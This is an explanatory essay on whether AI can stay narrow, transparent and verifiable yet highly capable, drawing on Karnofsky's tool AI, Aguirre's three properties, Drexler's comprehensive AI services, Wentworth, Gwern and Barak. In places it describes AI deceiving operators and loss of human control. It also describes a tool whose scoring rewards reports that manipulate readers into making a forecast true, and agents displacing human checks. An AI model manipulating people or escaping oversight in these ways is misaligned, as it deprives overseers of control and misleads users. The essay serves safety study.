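# How capable narrow, transparent and verifiable AI can become before it resembles general AI

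## What narrow, general, transparent and verifiable mean

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is competent in only one domain or a few. Examples include chess engines, programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and spelling checkers. A general system is competent across most cognitive domains, or can become so without anyone rebuilding it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a general system at or above the level of skilled humans. OpenAI and other companies have made AGI their goal. Some researchers would rather build narrow systems that are also transparent and verifiable. A system is transparent if people can see how it reaches its outputs, and verifiable if they can prove that it stays within stated limits. Nobody has settled how capable such a system can become before it turns into general AI.

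The question matters because the gravest risks attach mostly to general systems. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control), and systemic effects such as upheaval in labour markets. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually cited as "Levels of AGI", suggest that harm from narrow systems probably comes more from how people use them than from the systems themselves. They expect extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, mainly at the top of the general scale. So if useful AI can stay narrow, society can avoid those risks while giving up little. One reader of the essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* thinks safe narrow AI could deliver almost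 everything specific that people hope for from AGI, including longer lives and climate engineering. If that is wrong, avoiding the risks means giving up some benefits, and those benefits need to be identified.

### Performance and breadth

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term caught on among researchers who thought that projects like Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else, had lost sight of broadly capable machines.

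Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. This grid combines the two ratings and includes some of their examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
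| 0 No AI | – | calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people do the work) |
| 1 Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
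| 5 Superhuman | better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none yet |

Stockfish, a chess engine, is superhuman because no human can match it, and narrow because it only plays chess. AlphaFold is also superhuman and narrow. Its single task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it does this better than the world's top scientists.

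A current chatbot goes in the general column, but people disagree about the row. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "competent" at short essays and simple code but only "emerging" at most other things. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that they kept the "emerging" rating in their 2025 revision, although current systems are already superhuman at reading text and recalling information. *AGI is Here*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, models from early that year, count as AGI, but concedes that people often take the term to require continuous learning as well.

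The disagreement is hard to settle because the grid leaves two things unspecified. A system reaches a general level if it clears that level's threshold on a large enough share *q* of some list of tasks *T*. Morris and colleagues propose no *T* and say only that *q* will be very high and probably below 100%. The top row, superhuman, also covers every system that outperforms all humans, so two narrow systems in that row can differ enormously in what they make possible. A pocket calculator beats every human at long division and is kept out of that row only because it isn't counted as AI.

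Breadth, meanwhile, has only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out several levels of generality for AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that a choice between narrow and general is too crude. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between the two, for systems that handle diverse, complex tasks across several domains. The hard cases are in this middle category. A model that worked on proteins, genes and drug molecules, for example, would be broader than AlphaFold but still nowhere near general. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) has a rougher test that helps a little. A narrow system typically needs a human to reprogram or reconfigure it if the context or required behaviour changes slightly, as Stockfish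 would if pawns could move backwards.

### Three marks of generality

People may call a system general because it is competent in many domains, contains general-purpose machinery, or can learn new skills unaided. "Machinery" means parts that would do the same job in another domain, such as a planner, a learning procedure, or a world model (a representation of how an environment behaves that lets the system predict the results of actions). These three marks of generality often occur together, but they don't have to.

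A smartphone plans routes, translates menus, recognises faces and plays chess, but it uses a separate program for each job. Nothing in the route planner helps the chess program, so the phone has some breadth without any general machinery. By contrast, AlphaZero, another of the grid's superhuman narrow systems, used one procedure of self-play and search to master chess, shogi and Go. Yet each trained network played only its own game, and engineers had to supply the rules and start a new training run for each game.

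The ability to learn and breadth of skill don't always go together. Young children are flexible, fast learners but poor long-term planners, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in Scientific American. A four-year-old would fail most tests of skilled adult work but picks up new skills all the time. Chatbots have had the reverse profile. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored models against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Those totals are now out of date, but they reflected an uneven profile in which the models did well where knowledge counted and had a critical deficit in long-term memory storage. A chatbot can pick up a pattern from a few examples within a conversation, but its network does not change as a result, and information carries over to the next conversation only if other software saves it.

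Morris and colleagues count learning as part of breadth, since their definition of the general column includes "learning new skills". They deliberately leave out machinery because they think a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, though they allow in a footnote that research on how networks work internally might one day supply measures of process. Their approach is sensible for comparing products, but it leaves a gap for someone who wants assurance that a system will *stay* narrow, because a program could be placed in the grid's narrow column even if the machinery inside it were general.

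In their follow-up to the grid, Burnell and colleagues replace the single level with a profile of ten faculties, scoring learning separately from faculties such as perception and reasoning. They too measure only what a system accomplishes. They list learning among the areas where tests have large gaps in coverage, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) counts lifelong learning among the functions that current benchmarks largely fail to measure.

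A task is AGI-complete if any system that could do it well could also do everything else a general system does. The older term is AI-complete, and the list of tasks researchers have applied it to has changed over the decades.

### Autonomy is something else

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions towards a goal. Agency is separate from generality rather than a fourth mark of it. A robot vacuum cleaner is a very narrow agent, while a chatbot that only answers questions has broad abilities but does nothing on its own. Morris and colleagues therefore grade autonomy on its own scale, from "no AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with stating that generality does not require autonomy.

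The two scales do correlate. Morris and colleagues argue that capability "unlocks" higher autonomy, though nobody has to use it, and that the upper levels may work well only if a system has certain metacognitive skills, such as recognising when to ask a human for help. A designer who wants a reliable agent therefore has a reason to make it somewhat more general.

### Two kinds of transparency

Transparency is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its outputs. To understand a current chatbot, people can examine the trained network or the written reasoning. The network consists of the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The written reasoning consists of the intermediate steps that many systems now generate before a final answer.

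The written reasoning is in plain language, so it is far easier to read. But the network produces each step by the same obscure arithmetic that produces the answer, so a reader who follows every line has understood an argument for the answer, which may or may not describe the computation behind it. A small decision tree writes no reasoning, but anyone can trace how it got from the input to the answer.

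Access to a system's internal workings is not enough to make it transparent either. Deep Blue's engineers could inspect every step of its search, but the complete reason for a single move was a tree of many millions of positions, too many for a person to understand.

### Checking an answer and verifying a system

"Verifiable" also has two meanings. The first is output checking, which means confirming that one particular answer is right. Suppose a program takes a whole number that isn't prime and returns a divisor. If someone enters 8,051 and gets 83, they can confirm the answer with one division, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. They don't need to know how the program works.

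System verification means proving that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The precise statement of that property is called a specification. Here, the specification could be that for every non-prime *N* between 4 and 2⁶⁴, the program returns a *d* such that 1 < *d* < *N* and *d* divides *N*. That range contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ numbers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years, so whoever writes the proof has to reason about the program instead. If the program is a short loop that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until something divides *N*, a student can write the proof. If it is a neural network trained on examples, there are only weights to reason about, although each answer is still just as easy to check.

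A programmer can get part of the guarantee by adding a few lines that do the division and suppress any answer that fails. If the programmer proves those lines correct, the combined program never returns a wrong divisor, whatever the unverified part does. The proof does not establish how often the program returns a divisor at all. This method also works only for tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and decisively. A predicted protein structure has no such check, because someone has to determine the real structure in a laboratory to be sure of it.

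### The tool AI proposal

The dispute over whether AI can be capable without being dangerous predates modern chatbots. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which worked on how to make advanced AI "Friendly". One of his complaints was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Another reader reposted this complaint as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky had already discussed the idea in a May 2011 phone call with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and the two made an edited transcript of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

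Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Tools and agents both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given existing data *D*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool reports *A* to the user, along with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well. On this view, a tool has no wants and so no reason to trick anyone. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software.

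Tool AI in the broad sense is built to inform or assist people who still make the decisions, and to stay under their control. It does not have to be narrow. Karnofsky proposed limiting AI's autonomy but not its breadth. He defended a "tool-AGI", a fully general system that would give people transparent views of its reasoning and predictions.

He answered some objections in advance. If a tool needs more data, it can report this, and people can decide whether to collect it. If it helps improve its own code, the process can stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. If people build agents anyway to gain power, the remedy is security against those people.

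Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in the comments on Karnofsky's full essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that a powerful optimiser with a flaw in its mathematics goes wrong in much the same way whether it is called a tool or an agent, and that getting the mathematics right isn't much easier for a tool. He did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer, and he rejected the slogan that a sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent.

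A commenter on the reposted objection found a concrete place where this could happen. To score an action, the program has to predict an outcome, which could mean the outcome if people carry out the action or the outcome if the program *displays* it. In the second case, the score includes the report's effect on its reader. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. A program rewarded for accurate forecasts would then score very well, even if none of its code was written to deceive.

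Other objections were more about how people behave than about the software. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's essay said that he writes a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Another commenter worried about plans too complicated for the user to understand. Following driving directions is fairly harmless, but a person who carries out a vast plan on trust is only formally making the decision.

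Language models have since made the distinction look more like a difference in the surrounding software, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, than a difference in design. The same trained network can answer a question in a chat window or, once developers connect it to a browser and a command line, carry out a task. This supports Karnofsky to the extent that developers can leave execution out, but to the extent that anyone with access to the network can add it back, it favours his critics. A network that only answers questions might already contain something like a planner. That is a question about its internal workings, and in 2012 neither side had such a network to examine.

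## The case that narrow tools are enough

Karnofsky wanted AI without autonomy but was content for it to be fully general. More recent defenders of tools propose different limits. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, accept autonomy, generality or high intelligence in an AI system, but not all three at once. Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv recommend specialised systems because they expect them to perform better, and safety plays almost no part in their argument. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI as a whole can become general without any single system being general. They all believe people can get most of what they want from AI without building one all-purpose agent, but they disagree about what should stay narrow.

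### Two properties out of three

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. When he wrote, only humans had all three to a high degree. He argues that a machine with the same combination could replace people instead of assisting them.

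People keep some control over an AI system if it lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence. A system without autonomy depends on a person to act on its advice. One without generality is helpless outside its own domain, so a superhuman Go program cannot stop someone from switching it off. If a system lacks high intelligence, people can outthink it. Aguirre sorts systems by these properties in *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead.

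| High in | Example | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | auction-bidding bot | among the least problematic |
| Generality only | small language model | among the least problematic |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo | among the least problematic |
| Two of them | clever, general system that only answers questions | more useful and riskier; needs major efforts to manage |
| All three | full AGI, superintelligence | nobody should build it for now |

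Much of what Aguirre calls tool AI is not narrow, because his definition combines narrow AI with general-purpose AI at roughly human level, under guaranteed human control. He defines narrow AI by its predictability. A chess program may play moves that no human could foresee, but it will only ever play chess, whereas GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text and it gained many abilities they had not planned. He also describes a hybrid that developers might build with a fixed amount of computation, using half for a general model and half to train that model intensively in a few domains. The hybrid would be broad, with superhuman skill in those domains and near-human ability elsewhere.

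Tegmark's case for tools is more about strategy. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he argues against the plan for a coalition of democracies to reach AGI before its rivals. He says nobody knows how to control AGI, so the winner would lose control along with everyone else. Aguirre agrees, and says that a race between the United States and China would only determine which of them loses control to superintelligence first.

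Aguirre thinks people would give up surprisingly little by stopping at tools. In his view they have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and he quotes the economist Michael Webb's guess that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. Some of the most capable systems, in areas such as speech, images and scientific prediction, are already fairly narrow, and such systems can need little computation. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. Fields such as nuclear physics, biology and medicine don't need artificial experts, because human experts can supply what the tools lack.

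He admits that this is slower and that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive, which he considers a real drawback. As a rough illustration, suppose tools make 60% of the work in a research programme ten times faster, and experts do the other 40% at their old pace. The programme then takes 46% of its former time, so it goes a little over twice as fast. Even infinitely fast tools could not make it go more than two and a half times as fast, but a system that could also do the experts' share would not have that limit. The difference is smaller wherever AGI couldn't speed up the slow part either, such as waiting two years to see whether the patients in a trial relapse.

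Aguirre defends waiting by arguing that people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will share the benefits, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. That argument is better for a society than for a person with a terminal illness, who can't wait. It also assumes that all developers hold back, which Aguirre would enforce mainly by capping the computation they may use.

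The properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of them tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more economically valuable. A clever question-answerer is already general and intelligent, and new scaffolding can supply much of the autonomy. Aguirre suggests training such systems to plan badly or to avoid questions that call for action, and he wants a justified numerical limit on failures for any system that acts on its own.

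Even then, he thinks tool AI is only probably manageable. People could still use it to design chemical weapons, impersonate others or manipulate an audience, and it would displace many workers. His optimism also depends on tools staying about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025, and developers have since built much more powerful ones.

### Why a specialist might beat a generalist

Aguirre thinks that doing without AGI means giving something up, but that the gain in safety is worth it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that specialising means giving anything up. They argue that no system with finite resources can be good at everything, so the best systems will be specialists, and the same AI should not both predict protein structures and do laundry. If a developer spreads a budget *E* evenly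 over *n* tasks, each task gets *E*/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search. An algorithm tries points from a finite set, never the same one twice, and at each point it learns the value of some unknown function *f*. Let *d* be the list of values it has seen after *m* tries. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

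Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. Averaged over all functions, the two algorithms are equally likely to see any given list of values, so neither tends to find good points sooner.

A small example shows why. An algorithm is looking for a 1 among three points, each with the value 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions. Whichever point the algorithm tries first, it finds a 1 on four of them, and by its second try it has found one on six, whatever order it uses. If the values never fall from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. An algorithm that starts on the right then finds a 1 on its first try on three of these four functions, while one that starts on the left does so on only one.

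Real problems are more like the restricted set, because they come from a world with regularities: objects persist, nearby places have similar weather, and most sentences follow a grammar. An algorithm that exploits such a regularity can do well on a huge range of tasks without violating the theorem. Specialists have no advantage under the theorem either, because their average performance across all possible functions is the same as any other algorithm's. The theorem does imply that success requires assumptions that fit the problem, as Goldfeder and colleagues say. But how many useful problems one set of assumptions can fit depends on the world, and can't be derived from a theorem about all possible functions.

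The budget argument has a similar gap, because it assumes that work on one task is useless for the others. Suppose each of ten skills takes 90 units of effort on things they all share, such as language and basic physics, and 10 units on what is specific to it. Building ten separate specialists would take 1,000 units, and building one system with all ten skills would take 190. A specialist given the same 190 units could put 100 of them into what is specific to its skill, where the generalist puts 10, so it would probably still be better at that skill. But a company that wanted all ten skills would have good reason to build the generalist.

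Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. It can also hurt, an effect known as negative transfer, when the tasks compete for the same parts of a network or pull its weights in conflicting directions. They point to large models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and take this design as an acknowledgement that specialisation works. That seems fair, but such a model is still one broad system. Their best example of a true specialist is AlphaFold, which shows how far a system can get by concentrating on one task. It does not show that training on a wider range of tasks would have made AlphaFold worse.

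They also accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They expect the designers of a protein-folding system to need to know less and less about proteins, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on protein folding.

Their other main claim is that humans aren't general either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis and Musk made the weaker claim that the brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

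Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind. A real brain has limited time, memory and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they can't see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since a program that plays far better isn't particularly hard to write.

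Human brains can compute only a sliver of all possible functions, but that is a poor measure of generality. Nearly all possible functions are patternless tables of values that nobody would want to compute, and a machine that beat humans at every known task would also fail to compute almost all of them. Carlsen loses to computers at chess, but his skill is also evidence of human generality. Evolution never selected anyone for chess, and a brain that can play an invented game so well has a good deal of the adaptability that Hassabis had in mind.

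Goldfeder and colleagues value adaptability most. They propose replacing the idea of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from patterns in unlabelled data, to help.

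Learning new skills is one of the marks of generality, and a world model that serves many tasks is general-purpose machinery. A system with both would in effect be general, since it could become competent in any important domain without being rebuilt. Even if each of its skills were specialised, that would not reassure Aguirre. Much depends on whether the adapting happens inside the finished product or in a laboratory that produces a series of fixed specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues don't choose between these, but Drexler does.

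### Services that are general together

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a model he calls comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs on request, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Better translation systems are developed by other services, not by the translation system itself, and those services draw on basic algorithms research done by still others. Because developing new services is itself a service, the collection can grow to cover whatever people ask for. Drexler intends "comprehensive" to be as broad as the "general" in AGI.

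The collection as a whole therefore has the marks of generality, since it is broad, contains a general-purpose process for developing AI, and acquires new skills. Drexler argues that no single part has to combine these things or pursue its own goals in the world. People learn and act with the same brain, but a company can do the learning in one place and the acting in another. Self-driving cars already work roughly like this. A central development team collects data from the whole fleet, trains and tests a new version, and sends it to every car.

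He argues that this arrangement loses nothing in capability. In the usual story of runaway AGI, a system becomes very good at improving AI, then makes itself superhuman at everything else. Anyone who owned such a system would already have an automated AI developer and could use it to build whatever products people wanted, with tests between versions. Putting the whole process inside one self-modifying agent would add risk without adding new abilities.

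Drexler also expects optimisation to keep services on task, because a system under strong pressure to do a bounded job efficiently will not use computation on anything else. This works only where the extra reasoning doesn't improve the results. If wider knowledge improves them, the same pressure will preserve it. Drexler accepts that a service with a bounded task may have broad knowledge, since an excellent translator might need to draw on history, psychology and chemistry.

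### Who chooses the next step

Drexler takes biomedical research as a test case. Others had imagined a superintelligent agent with orders to cure cancer, which it might pursue by kidnapping people for experiments. In his model no system ever receives such an order, because the work is divided up. Suppose a company wants a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and uses these services:

1. A literature service ranks the proteins that might be driving the scarring.
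2. A structure service, like AlphaFold, predicts the shape of the most promising one.
3. A generator proposes ten million molecules that might fit a pocket in that protein.
4. A scorer estimates how well each molecule would bind and how toxic it would be, and passes on the best 200.
5. A synthesis service works out how to make them, and a robotic laboratory makes and tests them.

Three of the molecules bind well, but all three damage liver cells. The company could use the generator to design variants without the part that does the damage, have the scorer retrained, commission a new service that models the liver, or give up on this protein and return to step 1. None of the listed services can make that choice, because it depends on what all of them do, how much money is left, and how much harm patients would accept in exchange for a benefit.

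A fixed script could determine the next step. After any toxic result, for example, it might return to step 3 with an added constraint. This keeps every component narrow, but it works only for results that the script's writers foresaw.

A human project leader could make the decisions instead of an AI system, and Drexler expects this for the more important ones. He reasons that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, that strategic decisions rarely have to be made quickly, and that senior people will not want to give up their authority. In medicine, laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight anyway.

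The company could also add another service to coordinate the rest. Drexler allows for this, since he expects AI to automate managerial tasks as well as technical ones, and he counts coordinating other services as a service. The company can confine the coordinator to one project, give it a fixed budget, and shut it down when the project ends. But the coordinator still needs much of the breadth of understanding that dividing up the work had kept out of any single system. It has to interpret results from biology, chemistry and clinical medicine, work out whether the fault lies in a molecule or in one of the tools, and order a new tool if the one it needs doesn't exist.

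The number of decisions left to the coordinator depends largely on speed. If each round of synthesis takes a month, a person can make every choice and hardly delay the project. If the loop runs in simulation and completes a round every minute, nobody can review all 1,440 rounds a day. The company would probably let software decide within the loop and have people check the overall direction once a week. Drexler makes a similar division, in which competition pushes fast tactical decisions towards AI and leaves strategy to humans. But a strategic decision, such as whether to abandon a molecule, can become a tactical one if it comes up every minute instead of once a month.

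### Whether tools stay tools when combined

Even with a person in charge, a collection can have properties that none of its parts has. In an August 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that tool-ness is not composable, meaning that a system built entirely from harmless tools may not be a harmless tool itself. Transistors, for example, have no goals and no model of their users, and engineers understand what they do. But if AI agents are possible at all, someone can build one out of transistors. Wentworth's title makes the same claim about interpretability. People may understand every component of a system and still not understand what the components do together.

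The drug pipeline can go wrong in this way on a small scale, without anything resembling an agent. Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 is excellent, and that the scorer wrongly rates one in every 1,000 of the others as excellent. Even with this low error rate, the scorer will approve about 10,000 bad molecules and at most 100 good ones out of ten million. A shortlist of 200 from that group will contain about two good molecules, even though the generator and the scorer both perform as their makers promised.

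Wentworth's argument limits what people can infer about a system from its parts. It doesn't imply that every combination of tools becomes an agent, and engineers can look for combinations that don't. Drexler took a compatible position in 2019, conceding that some configurations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed more study.

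Drexler argued that a structured system of AI services should be easier to keep safe than an agent that rewrites itself. Developers can test its components separately, have independent systems criticise each other's proposals, and drop designs that misbehave. This is plausible if the components really are independent and people can follow what passes between them, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and Drexler didn't claim that it did. He also thought that somebody would probably use the services to build an AGI agent unless others actively prevented it.

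Another objection is that a safe collection of services might be too weak to compete. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times over a period of months, presents his objections as a dilemma in *Comments on CAIS*, the forum version of his *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that it is harder to ensure that more powerful services are safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

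The drug example suggests why integration might help. A single network that was trained on the literature and also proposed the molecules could connect the liver damage with a remark in an old paper about a similar compound. Separate services would have to pass that remark through an interface, and would lose it if the interface had no field for it.

Drexler replied in 2019 that a single agent would be no easier to build than a set of separate services. An agent that designs drugs has to perform the same functions as the services do, so combining them in one system hides the complexity without removing it. At the time nobody knew how to build such an agent, and its defenders could not say how it would work internally.

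Large language models weakened this reply. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the critic the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy.

Drexler revisited the report after GPT-4 appeared. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly undercut his argument about complexity, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He kept the rest of his model, and in his view general ability makes it easier to create specialised systems. Developers still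 adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, because this makes the models cheaper and more reliable, and many practical systems still link several models together.

A service built on a general model is narrow in a different way from a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which can't write an email whatever its instructions. A language model instructed to score molecules has a narrow job, but the underlying network may be broad enough to plan the whole project. Its instructions, extra training and surrounding software confine it to that job, and people can change all of these.

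The independent checks also become less reliable if the generator and its critic are copies of the same network, because they are likely to share blind spots and the critic may miss the errors that matter. Drexler proposes making the copies differ through training and prompting, and giving them no shared memory. Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a way to build tool AI, but he is stricter about the components. Keep The Future Human recommends composite systems in which some components may be black boxes, but none may be close to AGI by itself. Narrow programs like AlphaFold would easily meet that condition, but copies of one leading language model might not, even if each copy had only a small job.

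## The case that high capability brings generality with it

Drexler and Aguirre assume that people can make AI much more capable and still choose how broad or autonomous each system is. Gwern, Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others doubt this. They think that capability eventually brings breadth or autonomy with it, either because a system can't do hard enough work without them or because nobody will want a system that lacks them. Some of these arguments concern agency and others generality, but discussions often fail to distinguish them. Even a proof that the best share-trading programs must be agents would not count against narrow AI, because an agent that only trades shares is still narrow.

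### Choices inside the computation

Gwern's essay contains a technical argument and an economic one. The technical argument would hold even if nobody ever sold an AI system:

1. A system that learns or computes faces many choices, such as which part of an input to examine, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from, how to arrange its own network, and which experiment to run next.
2. A system that learns to make these choices from their results does better than one whose designers fixed them in advance.
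3. A system that learns to choose actions from their results is an agent.
4. Therefore the most intelligent systems will be agents, even at jobs that only call for an answer.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to within one degree, where in a range of 1,000 degrees a compound breaks down. If she tests random temperatures, she will need about a thousand tests to get close enough on both sides of the answer. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For an error of ε, the number of tests grows with 1/ε when she tests at random, but only with log(1/ε) when she tests the middle. Gwern cites a textbook result of this form.

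Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably not include a successful grip, so a program that only studied the collection would have no success to learn from. A program that tries its best guess and improves on it can learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that had not appeared in human games.

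Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except report its conclusions, so every tool is a special case of an agent. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much better the agent is, and Gwern accepts that someone could agree with it and still think the two are equally intelligent. It also assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

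The second premise is empirical, and Gwern supports it with dozens of machine-learning results. He admits that such systems are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and use some of their data to learn how to choose. The third premise is a very broad definition. It counts attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others, as a kind of agency. Nearly every language model uses attention, so by this standard a chatbot that only answers questions is already partly an agent, which makes the conclusion easier to accept and much less alarming.

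None of this makes a system broad. AlphaGo chose its own moves but played only Go. But one of Gwern's examples does bear on generality. He imagines a company that lets customers upload any dataset along with a measure of success. A master network then designs a smaller network for each customer, using what it has learned from thousands of earlier jobs. The master network would be general-purpose machinery that acquires new skills, much like the development services in Drexler's model, though the networks it designs could all be narrow.

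### Agency as a thin layer

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that intelligence depends on agency in this way. His essay *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) notes that a person with a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, although the forklift has no aims of its own. He thinks language models supply intelligence as forklifts supply strength. He estimates that developers of the chatbots of 2023 used over 99.9% of the training computation to teach a network to predict how a text continues. A little further training, or just a prompt, then turned the predictor into an assistant or an agent. If most of a system's capability comes from learning to predict static data, agency can be a small addition, and many people and programs with different aims can use the same predictor.

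Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them. He and Gwern disagree about where a system's ability comes from, which researchers can partly measure by comparing models before and after each stage of training. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This supports Gwern's view, at least in subjects like programming where software can score the attempts. But the models are still trained first on prediction, and Barak could still be right that most of the intelligence comes from that stage, even after a good deal of extra training.

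A pure predictor may not be free of agency. Gwern thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Barak agrees that such a model can play the role of an agent if prompted to. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a later retrospective on the debate, adds that a tool with an explicit goal might in some ways be easier to predict than ChatGPT.

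Even if Barak is right, his reply does not help the case for narrow systems. He describes the predictor as a generic problem-solver that could become arbitrarily intelligent, and the forklift is useful because it can lift anything. Separating intelligence from agency would produce Karnofsky's tool-AGI, but not a powerful system that is competent in only one domain.

### What buyers want

Gwern's economic argument would hold even if tools and agents were equally intelligent:

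1. As machines speed up the rest of a process, the human step takes up more and more of the time.
2. As machines improve, the people who check them eventually cause more errors than they catch.
3. Buyers want results, and advice is only a substitute.
4. Therefore companies and armies that use agents will outcompete those that keep people in the loop.

All three premises are empirical, and they become true at different times in different fields. In share trading, where rivals act in microseconds, a system that waits for a person can't compete. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute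 mainly by preparing openings.

In a commercial example, YouTube switched from a recommender that predicted which video a user would watch next to one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. The paper's lead author called the change the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could lead users towards unfamiliar material. YouTube's engineers made the recommender more effective by giving it some influence over what people would want.

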